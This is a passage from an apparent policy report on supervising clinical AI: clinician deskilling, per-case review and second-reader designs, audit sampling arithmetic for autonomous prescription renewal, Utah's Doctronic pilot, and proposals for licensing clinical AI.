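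If AI was the cause, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six of every 100 patients after only three months. But the study was not randomised, and the review notes that the patients, the season or some other trend could account for the difference. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in total after they introduced AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

#### Later studies

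A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers had removed it. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
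|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced doctors (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the group's rate without AI was about the same at the end as at the start, so there was no clear sign that they had lost skill or learned much from the tool. Between the first phase and the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

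This is reassuring, but the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors as a group also saw older patients in that phase, and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes tend to raise the share of patients with polyps, and the comparison did not adjust for them, so they could hide a loss. The experienced doctors gained nothing from AI while using it. Some found its sounds disturbing, so they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it.

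The two studies also measured different things, because the doctors in Norway had stopped using AI by the last phase, while those in Poland were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. If so, both results could be right, and the Polish one is more relevant to supervision, because a supervising doctor has to notice errors while regularly using AI. A hospital that tested doctors after a few months without AI could miss the problem.

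Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster than before, while those who found few showed no significant change. But the study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary practice to improve doctors' skill and hide a loss caused by AI.

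Trainees who use AI may never acquire a skill that an older doctor could lose. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI helped these endoscopists detect more adenomas. It says the priority for research is how using AI affects their later performance without it.

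#### Periodic unaided practice

Because skill might fade, a board could require doctors to work without AI from time to time. None of these studies tested whether that preserves skill, and working unaided could harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per 100 with AI than without it. Their patients would lose the most if they worked without it, although these doctors probably most need the practice.

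Practice on stored cases avoids this. A radiologist can read old scans whose diagnosis is known, and an endoscopist can mark polyps on recordings, although recordings do not test how well the doctor moves the camera. During a real colonoscopy, a colleague could watch the AI's display and speak up only if the doctor passes a marked polyp, so the doctor would practise unaided while the patient kept most of the AI's benefit.

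Stored cases are also better than a doctor's everyday results for detecting fading skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 825 from after it. That is more than all 19 Polish doctors together did in either period. A test needs far fewer cases if every recording contains a polyp, because every case then gives the doctor something to find.

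A hospital should test its doctors before introducing an AI tool, because otherwise it cannot tell a lost skill from one the doctor never had. The Polish result suggests a second test after about three months of regular use. Later tests could coincide with the review of privileges that hospitals already carry out about every two years, with earlier tests for any doctor whose score has dropped. The two-year interval is only for convenience, because nobody has measured how quickly doctors lose these skills or how much practice restores them.

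## How to organise a team in which a doctor reviews each AI output

Under *per-case review*, a doctor examines each AI output before it affects the patient. A doctor who does this well in a test may do it badly in a department that allows 40 seconds per output. The hospital has to decide who judges each case first, which cases get a second reader, how much time each review gets and who may switch the tool off.

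### Who judges first

Evidence from written cases does not clearly favour having doctors form their own view before they see the AI's answer. This order seems to protect against automation bias, because doctors cannot copy an answer they have not seen. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, overall scores were similar whether the doctor or the AI went first. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

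Doctors may be reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed difficult hormone disorders alone and then looked at the analysis of an AI system called PULSE. Each specialist corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses. PULSE's first choice was right in only 57% of the study's 82 cases, so it could not have corrected all their errors.

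The doctor's answers can also influence the AI's. In the trial by Everett's team, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on them anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can help or harm. An AI that has seen the doctor's mistake may agree with it, and the doctor may then take the agreement as confirmation.

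The doctor and the AI can also judge each case separately, with other people settling any disagreement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the first judgements independent, but it takes more of the doctors' time than any other arrangement.

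A cheaper version needs only one doctor. The software runs the AI in the background while the doctor records a short first answer, then displays both answers so the doctor can make a final decision. Neither initial answer can influence the other, and the hospital gets a record of how often the doctor caught the AI's errors and how often the doctor rejected a correct AI answer. If the hospital stores only the final decision, it cannot tell whether the doctor reviewed the case and agreed with the AI or accepted its answer without looking.

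Patients seem to want this independence. *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on focus groups with 34 patients in Germany. Many wanted the doctor to make a separate assessment, not just check that the AI's answer was plausible. One feared that results would "simply be checked off more quickly" as each doctor relied on the one before. The participants were mostly well-educated volunteers, and the discussions took place in 2022 and 2023, so other patients may feel differently now. Even so, a hospital that shows doctors the AI's answer first should not tell patients they are getting an independent opinion.

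#### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check clinicians' work, but the clinicians still make every decision. Most patients see a clinical officer, a licensed clinician with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o in the studies below, reads the record each time the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

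The timing of the check mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often already explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers, half of whom Penda had randomly assigned to use the tool. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of the records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were authors. The tool also prompted officers to write fuller notes, which may have made some of their care look better to the doctors rating it.

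Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond to the calls.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a larger test of patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. The rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower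 to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

The officers' response to red alerts may help explain the result. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in 28.4% of cases. A good tool can therefore lose much of its value when people do not act on its advice.

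Some patients probably did benefit. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her find an infant's abnormal heart sound, which she would normally have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### Which cases get a second reader

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. This takes a lot of work, most of it on images that show no cancer, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could choose which mammograms needed a second reader.

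*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a system in which an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists looked at each image first without the AI's marks, then with them if the score was 8 or higher. They could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two colleagues decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

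The AI therefore never cleared a woman by itself. But the radiologists' first look was only partly independent, because they could see the risk score throughout and a second reader could see the first reader's assessment. Radiologists also had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong.

Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings than the group with standard double reading. In the full trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

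Finding more cancers helps patients only if those cancers would otherwise have caused harm. The trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore focus on *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect but which were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18%, which met its target of ruling out a 20% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

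This is the strongest evidence so far for any of these arrangements because it includes an outcome that matters to patients, although not deaths. One experienced radiologist with this AI, plus a second for the riskiest tenth, did at least as well as two radiologists without it. The evidence cannot show how much of the benefit came from the AI's marks, its scores or the choice of second readings. All the reading took place at one centre, where most of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so a hospital with less experienced readers may not get the same result.

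#### What a second reader adds

If a hospital's AI produces 300 outputs a day and a doctor spends two minutes on each, review takes ten hours a day. If 3% of the outputs are wrong, there are nine errors a day. A doctor who catches 60% of them corrects 5.4 a day on average and misses 3.6, which adds up to about 1,300 missed errors a year.

A second doctor who reviewed all 300 outputs would add another ten hours. If each doctor caught 60% of the errors they saw, only 1.4 a day would get through (9 × 0.4 × 0.4). But the errors the first doctor misses are usually harder to catch than the rest, so the actual number would probably be higher.

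Mammography gives a rough idea of the difference. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. In MASAI's group without AI, two readers found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.76. If the second reader contributed 0.44 of those 5.0, the first reader alone would have found about 4.6 and missed 2.2. The first reader would therefore have found two-thirds of all the cancers, but the second only a fifth of those the first missed. The figures come from different screening programmes, so this is only an estimate.

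The hospital could also give a second reader only the riskiest outputs. Say that it can pick out 60 of the 300 that contain six of the nine errors:

| | Hours a day | Errors that pass if the second reader catches 60% of the first's misses | If 20% | If none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One reader for all 300** | 10 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| **Two readers for all 300** | 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| **A second reader for the riskiest 60** | 12 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

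Targeted review gives two-thirds of the benefit of full double reading and takes a fifth of the extra time. But if the second reader catches 20% of the errors the first one missed, even full double reading prevents less than one extra error a day. By the break-even formula given earlier, the first review already does more harm than good if the doctor wrongly overrides more than about five of the 291 correct outputs. A second reader who can also override the AI adds to that risk. Sending disagreements to a third doctor is safer than letting either reader overrule the AI alone.

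Two readers miss the same errors when they have the same evidence. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, looked back at the screening mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland who later had interval cancers. Even in retrospect, radiologists could find no sign of cancer on the mammograms of 82 women. Another reader might have helped with the other 37. Seeing the same wrong AI suggestion gives both readers one more reason to make the same mistake.

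A second check is worth more if it brings in something new. The second doctor could examine the patient, order a different test, or read the image without seeing the AI's output or the first doctor's opinion.

Choosing the 60 outputs is also difficult, because the AI's own score is a poor guide to its confident mistakes. A cancer that the AI misses gets a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a mammography AI. Both gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of these cancers would have had only one reader. A hospital should add other reasons for a second reading, such as a patient unlike those in the AI's training data, a disagreement between the doctor's first answer and the AI's, or a symptom the AI was not given.

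### How much time each review gets

Two minutes per output may be too little. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites a study in which radiologists took about two and a half minutes per mammogram, with or without AI. At that speed, 300 outputs would take more than 12 hours. The saving in MASAI came from dropping second readings rather than from faster reading. Checking can also add time. In Penda's first study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although in the later trial it took 11 minutes in both groups.

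To save more of the doctor's time, Google tested g-AMIE, a system in which the AI interviews the patient and the doctor reviews the case later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The AI asked questions by text without giving advice, then wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor read the note and the transcript, made changes, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

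The review took the doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The AI's notes led to better final diagnoses than notes written under the same rules by less experienced doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, though these clinicians were not used to working that way.

According to independent evaluators, the doctors' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. The doctors did remove facts that the AI had invented, and some edits had other purposes, such as shortening long notes. But reviewing took a lot of mental effort, and some doctors complained that they could not easily contact the patient. In this arrangement, as in the vignette experiments, doctors miss what they would learn from seeing and questioning the patient. The study involved no real patients, so it could not measure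 whether anyone's health improved.

#### Review as a formality

A common objection to per-case review is that busy doctors will approve everything. The arithmetic supports it. A doctor who must review 300 outputs in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, or 48 if only half the shift is available for review. About one output in 33 contains an error, so a doctor who always clicks "agree" is right 97% of the time and rarely finds out about the errors. In an experiment by Rosbach's team, pathologists relied more on AI when they were under time pressure.

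If this happens, the AI's output reaches the patient unchecked, while both the patient and the hospital believe a doctor has reviewed it. That may be worse than openly using the AI without review, because nobody looks for another safeguard.

The hospital can prevent some of this by limiting the number of outputs per doctor. At two minutes each, a doctor can review 120 outputs in a four-hour session, so 300 outputs need two and a half sessions. Cases above a doctor's limit should wait or go to a colleague. If neither is possible, the hospital should use the tool for fewer patients. The hospital should also record how long doctors spend on each review and whether they open the original image. A typical review time of ten seconds is a warning, but a long one proves little, since a doctor can leave a case open while doing something else.

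Penda's experience suggests that people can also get better at responding to alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. After Penda fixed technical faults and began coaching its staff, the share fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Some of the officers who had ignored the most alerts did not sustain their improvement, so coaching may not be enough for everyone.

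### Who may switch the tool off

Any doctor should be able to disregard the tool for a particular patient without asking permission. Stopping it for the whole hospital is a bigger step, so a named senior clinician with the authority to do so should be on duty at all hours. That clinician should not have to consult the manufacturer or the manager who bought the tool.

In the trial by Agweyu's team, an independent safety board could recommend changing, suspending or ending the use of AI. The researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours. A hospital could give a similar role to a small committee and let the clinician on duty suspend the tool until the committee meets. The committee, rather than the clinician who suspended the tool, would then decide when to restart it.

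It helps to agree in advance on what should trigger a suspension of the AI tool. The MASAI trial required screening with AI to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. At the safety check, it had found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for standard reading. The limit was low, because the AI group could have found 40% fewer cancers than the other group and still passed. A hospital should set its limit close to the results it had before it introduced the tool.

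The hospital also has to be able to manage without the tool. Going back to double reading in MASAI would have meant about 80% more readings. A department that has let radiologists leave because AI reduced the work may be unable to switch the AI off safely, so it should keep an arrangement with another hospital or a plan to postpone less urgent cases.

### What the hospital has to do

An individual doctor cannot do most of the work that makes review effective. Before Penda introduced the current version of its tool, its quality team reviewed 100 cases from the previous version and found no unsafe advice. The team also built a "shadow mode" that ran the AI silently, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. A hospital should validate its tools in this way before using them and again after each update. In the comparison of two versions of a mammography AI, the older version gave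 the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. The same rule for second readings would therefore select different women after an update.

Training should continue after the tool goes live. In Penda's first month, when officers had received only initial training, the tool had no clear effect on treatment errors. The 13% reduction came in the following weeks, when respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed real alerts with them. The tool also became faster and more reliable during this time, so coaching may explain only part of the reduction.

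Penda told each officer how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they compared with colleagues, and many were surprised. A hospital should be careful with this measure, because it counts agreement with the AI as success. The panel in the later trial judged 4% of the red-alert advice to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and an officer who rightly ignored that advice would look worse. Reports to doctors should show both the AI errors they caught and the correct outputs they rejected. The reports should also cover cases without an alert, because in Penda's first study reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits that the tool had finally marked green for diagnosis.

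The hospital needs a log of errors and near misses that any staff member can add to. For each incident, Penda's reviewers asked whether the AI had caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or given a warning that nobody followed. In one case, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, but Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record this and did not display alerts reliably.

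The software should therefore record when each alert appeared on someone's screen and when that person responded, as well as what the AI produced. If nobody responds to an urgent alert within a few minutes, the software should send it to a second named clinician. Doctors reviewing less urgent outputs need a next step for cases they are unsure about, such as a consensus meeting or a call to the patient.

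Finally, the hospital should measure the catch rate by seeding errors in routine work. None of the trials above did this. For images, the hospital could take old cases with a known diagnosis, attach a wrong AI output to each and put them in the queue under invented names. The software would block any resulting report or order, and tell the doctor about the error straight after the decision. Doctors should know that the hospital does this, but not when.

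Three seeded cases a day would add six minutes to the ten hours of review. After 20 working days the hospital would have 60 results, enough to estimate a team's catch rate to within about 12 percentage points, but not to judge each doctor. If the team caught only 20% of errors, it would miss about seven of the nine real errors each day. The hospital should then reduce the workload and measure again. If the rate stays low when doctors have enough time, it should suspend the tool or add another safeguard.

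## Supervising AI that acts without a doctor checking each case

An *autonomous clinical AI* diagnoses, prescribes or triages without a doctor reviewing each case. Most of its decisions reach patients before any doctor has checked them, so a board cannot judge the supervising doctor by the share of errors they catch. The doctor has to assess the system as a whole and decide what it may do and when to stop it.

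### The supervisor's new tasks

Suppose a group of clinics uses an AI to renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets. A patient who is running out answers the AI's questions, and the AI either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. In a typical month it renews 10,000 prescriptions and refers 500 patients.

The supervisor first decides which drugs and patients the AI may handle. Lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, can raise potassium to a dangerous level, especially in patients whose kidneys are failing or who also take spironolactone. The supervisor might let the AI renew it only if the patient has had a normal potassium test in the past year and doesn't take spironolactone. This rule works only if the AI has the test result and a full list of the patient's drugs. If a cardiologist at another hospital prescribed spironolactone and the AI can't see that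 record, the AI has to ask the patient.

At ten minutes each, 500 referrals a month take 83 hours of doctors' time, and a clinic that doesn't have those hours will leave patients waiting without tablets. The supervisor should also watch for changes in the number of referrals. If it falls from 500 to 200 after a software update, the AI may be handling more cases safely, or it may be missing dangerous ones. To find out, the supervisor can run the new version on cases that the previous version referred, and read the ones it would now renew.

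Other trends can reveal a fault before anyone reports harm. A sudden drop in the number of patients with a recent potassium result might mean that the connection to the laboratory has failed. Complaints and emergency visits also matter, but they come late, and patients may not connect a fall at home with a renewal three weeks earlier.

Finally, the supervisor needs the power to stop the AI, preferably for one drug at a time. Stopping it can cause harm, because thousands of people may be expecting tablets. Someone has to take over the renewals and find the patients who have already received an incorrect renewal.

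### What an audit can and cannot do

The supervisor can't read 10,000 records a month but can check a random sample. If 1% of renewals are wrong, the chance that one chosen at random is right is 0.99, and the chance of finding at least one error among 300 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.049 = 95%

Conversely, a supervisor who checks 300 random renewals and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

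Both statements depend on the auditor recognising every error. An auditor who recognises only 60% of them has an 84% chance of finding one, and would need to check about 500 renewals to get back to 95%. The clinic can measure the share an auditor recognises by planting errors in the audit. If the auditor catches 60% of the planted errors and finds errors in 0.6% of the real renewals, the true error rate is probably nearer 1%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

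Rare errors are a bigger problem. If one renewal in 1,000 could kill the patient, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 3,000. A random sample also contains few unusual patients. If 2% of patients have failing kidneys, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. If the AI got a fifth of those patients wrong, the auditor would have about a 30% chance of seeing none of the errors. Deliberately choosing 14 patients with failing kidneys would reduce that chance to about 4%. A supervisor who knows which patients are most at risk can therefore learn more from a small audit than one who only samples at random.

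Audits are slow to show that a system is getting worse. At an error rate of 1%, a monthly sample of 300 contains three errors on average, but some months will have five or six by chance. If supervisors investigate only when there are seven or more, they will miss a doubling of the error rate in about 60% of months. Pooling three months of audits would detect it about 80% of the time, but by then many more patients would have received wrong renewals.

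The auditor also can't find everything in the record. If the AI never asked about dizziness, a dizzy patient's record may look normal. Phoning some patients would help.

#### The patients outside the sample

An audit measures how well the system works, but it does nothing directly for the patients it leaves out. In the example, 100 of the 10,000 renewals are wrong each month. The table assumes that a doctor takes two minutes to check a renewal and recognises 60% of errors:

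| | Doctor's time a month | Wrong renewals stopped | Wrong renewals that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor checks every renewal first** | 333 hours | 60 | 40 |
| **Doctor checks a random 300 first** | 10 hours | About 2 | About 98 |
| **Doctor checks a random 300 afterwards** | 10 hours | 0 | 100 |

An audit protects other patients through the actions that follow its findings. If the auditor notices one patient who takes both lisinopril and spironolactone, correcting that prescription helps only that patient, but searching the records for everyone who takes both drugs, and blocking such renewals until a doctor has seen the patient, could help dozens. An audit that produces only a monthly percentage misses most of this benefit.

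The table doesn't prove that a doctor should check every renewal. When an AI is this accurate, even a low rate of wrongful overrides can add more errors than the doctor catches, as shown earlier. Checking every renewal also takes time that doctors could spend with patients. An audit may be better when the AI is accurate and a single error does little damage, but it is a poor choice when one error could kill someone, because a patient may die before the audit reveals a problem.

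### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah was the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). Politico reported in January 2026 that the chatbot, from a company called Doctronic, could renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The pilot excluded injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

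When a patient in Utah opens a web page, the system retrieves their prescription history and lists the drugs it can renew. It then asks the questions a doctor would ask. It sends the prescription to a pharmacy if the answers raise no concern, and refers the patient to a doctor if it is uncertain.

Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI could renew prescriptions in that class by itself. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations wrote to the FSMB, objecting that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in designs like this.

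A first stage of 250 reviews is a sensible precaution, but it gives limited reassurance. If the doctors found no errors in a class and would have recognised any that were there, the state could be fairly confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. If they would have recognised only 60% of errors, that limit would rise to about 2%. The state also has to decide what error rate is acceptable, because requiring a certain number of reviews doesn't set one.

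#### The dispute with the medical board

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, not its medical board, approved the pilot. Utah has a *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme that lets companies try a product while the state suspends some of its usual rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that officials had waived the requirements that would normally prevent an AI from handling prescriptions, and that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

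In a letter dated 20 April 2026, Alan Smith, chair of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, called on the state to suspend the pilot. Sherman, the Federation lawyer, told a conference of regulators that the state had declined. The pilot was still going ahead at the end of July, when Public Citizen and its allies asked the FSMB to press other state boards to oppose such systems.

Their main clinical objection is that a renewal can require as much judgement as a new prescription. The patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the first. They also object to the evidence. Politico reported that Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors on 500 urgent care cases and found that their treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. Public Citizen complains that the validation that companies cite often comes from simulations,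 their own preprints or settings quite different from those where patients now use the tools. This criticism seems fair for Doctronic's figure, because choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from noticing that someone who has taken a drug for six years should now stop, and an AI can agree with a doctor who is wrong.

The state's best defence of the pilot is that many patients have no doctor available to renew their prescriptions. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) describes the purpose as relieving severe shortages of clinicians. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets is also at risk, and a busy doctor may approve a renewal without asking questions. A fair assessment would therefore compare the pilot's results with what would have happened to the same patients without it.

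Utah does not appear to have published results that would allow this comparison. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public data on how many renewals the reviewing doctors reversed, how many patients the AI referred or whether anyone came to harm. It would also help to know how many patients ran out of their medicine, both in the pilot and among similar patients who renewed the usual way.

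Utah has begun to fill some of the gaps. Undated state slides describe an AI Work Group that reviews what an AI system would be allowed to do and the evidence that it is competent, then advises the medical board. The state acknowledges in the slides that there is no framework for competency, scope or oversight, and no standard way to report near misses and adverse events. Until reporting is standardised, the state may depend on Doctronic to tell it when something has gone wrong.

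#### Who should give permission

Delaware, Kansas and Texas have also created sandboxes for healthcare AI, and by June 2026 seven more states were considering bills. Each state has to decide who controls entry to its sandbox. Public Citizen thinks officials with expertise in technology should defer to medical boards on clinical matters. Others worry that boards made up largely of doctors will protect doctors' work from competition.

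Both concerns are reasonable. An AI office may not know that lisinopril and spironolactone are dangerous together, and a medical board may not know how large an audit has to be. A state could let the AI office run the sandbox but require it to give the medical board all the audit data and to respond publicly if the board asks for a suspension. This would also make it easier to tell whether the board's objections were about safety or competition.

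### Competing plans for regulating autonomous AI

#### Licensing the software

In November 2025 Eric Bressman, a hospital doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. The software would have to pass tests of competence, maintain its certification and face public discipline. Their article in JAMA Internal Medicine, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argues that this could be more agile than existing regulation, according to HealthExec's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*.

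This improves on approving a device once because a regulator could start with a narrow licence, widen it as evidence accumulated, and restrict it if an update made the software worse. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* reports that Bressman wants one central system, either inside the FDA or in a new office. In the same piece, Bergman calls on Congress to create a federal office, funded by developer fees, that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. A national system would avoid 50 separate reviews of the same software, but a mistake by the national regulator would affect every state.

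The comparison with doctors is weakest on testing. A doctor who passes a hard examination can usually handle easier problems in the same field. In Medscape's *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026), an expert, McCoy, warns that AI has a "fragile frontier", where a model does extremely well on one test and fails badly on another. McCoy therefore wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board examinations. Discipline also works differently, because the threat of losing a licence may make a doctor more careful but can't deter software. The penalty therefore has to fall on the company.

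#### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute, a think tank, has written a model law that any state could adopt, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). Under the Act, a state would license the company that runs a clinical AI service, as it might any other healthcare provider. All fully autonomous services would need a licence. A licensed service could prescribe drugs other than controlled substances, and some licences would not depend on FDA clearance.

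A new company would normally start with a provisional licence for at least two years. During that time the state could limit how many patients the AI treats, where it treats them and for which conditions, and could require doctors to confirm a set number of its decisions first. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performed at least as well as human clinicians.

The state would have 30 days to decide whether an application was complete and then 90 days to grant or refuse a licence, with 30 more if the application needed a full ethical review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days once it swore that it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements.

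The institute argues that long waits for care already harm patients, so regulators who delay are choosing to let that harm continue. A deadline prevents a regulator from blocking a good service by ignoring it. But if the licence is granted automatically when the deadline passes, an understaffed agency could allow an AI to start treating patients before anyone has finished checking it. It would be safer to respond to a missed deadline by refunding the company's fee or letting the company ask a court to order a decision.

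Some of the act's exceptions are also large. A patient with a severe or chronic illness could use the service despite the limits on places and patient numbers if a doctor provided a referral or attestation. These patients may need care most, but they also have the most complicated prescriptions. The act requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their software for two years so that an auditor can replay a decision. But it exempts parts the company can't access, such as another supplier's general-purpose language model, which may have made the decision.

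The act would make new restrictions hard to impose. The state could not adopt a general rule that materially narrowed what licensed AI may do without substantial evidence of a risk to patients and the agreement of six of the nine advisory board members. The four members who must be licensed healthcare professionals could not pass a restriction by themselves, but any four members could block one, even if an audit had found a serious problem. The state could still discipline an individual company.

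#### Keeping the licence for doctors

The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, distinguishes automating medical tasks from automating the practice of medicine, and wants doctors to lead in deciding where the boundary lies, according to 葉's *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制* (2026).

In October 2026, the AMA published a framework under which AI agents can gain clinical authority but must earn it through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). Later that month, it set out how different parties should share responsibility for failures (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

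An agent that has earned authority might do much the same work as one with Bressman's licence, but the AMA would not give it a doctor's legal status. Withholding that status prevents hospitals from treating the software as the responsible practitioner, and patients from thinking they have seen a doctor. The AMA also represents people whose work AI might replace, so regulators should ask what evidence it would accept before an agent could act alone.

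#### The medical boards' plan

Autonomous AI is a particular problem for state boards because they regulate doctors rather than tools. If a company sells an AI service directly to patients, there may be no treating doctor for the board to discipline.

The workgroup the FSMB formed in May 2026 is therefore paying particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a physician. Its task includes sandboxes, services sold directly to consumers and the standard of care for AI tools. In November the FSMB and the AMA concluded in a joint report that existing rules on licensing and negligence were not designed for AI. They called for a clearer line between assisting a doctor and practising medicine.

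*Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported on 8 December that the FSMB was recommending doctor-level standards for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. The recommendations will not bind anyone unless state boards adopt them, and the FSMB's delegates are not due to vote until April 2027. A doctor-level standard would define how well the AI must perform, but state boards that adopted it would still need someone they could hold to it.

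The plans differ most in what they expect of the human supervisor and who would answer for an error:

| | What the human supervisor must know or do | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Bressman and colleagues** | Supervise the restricted and high-risk uses | Clinician and institution for those uses; developer for lower-risk autonomous uses |
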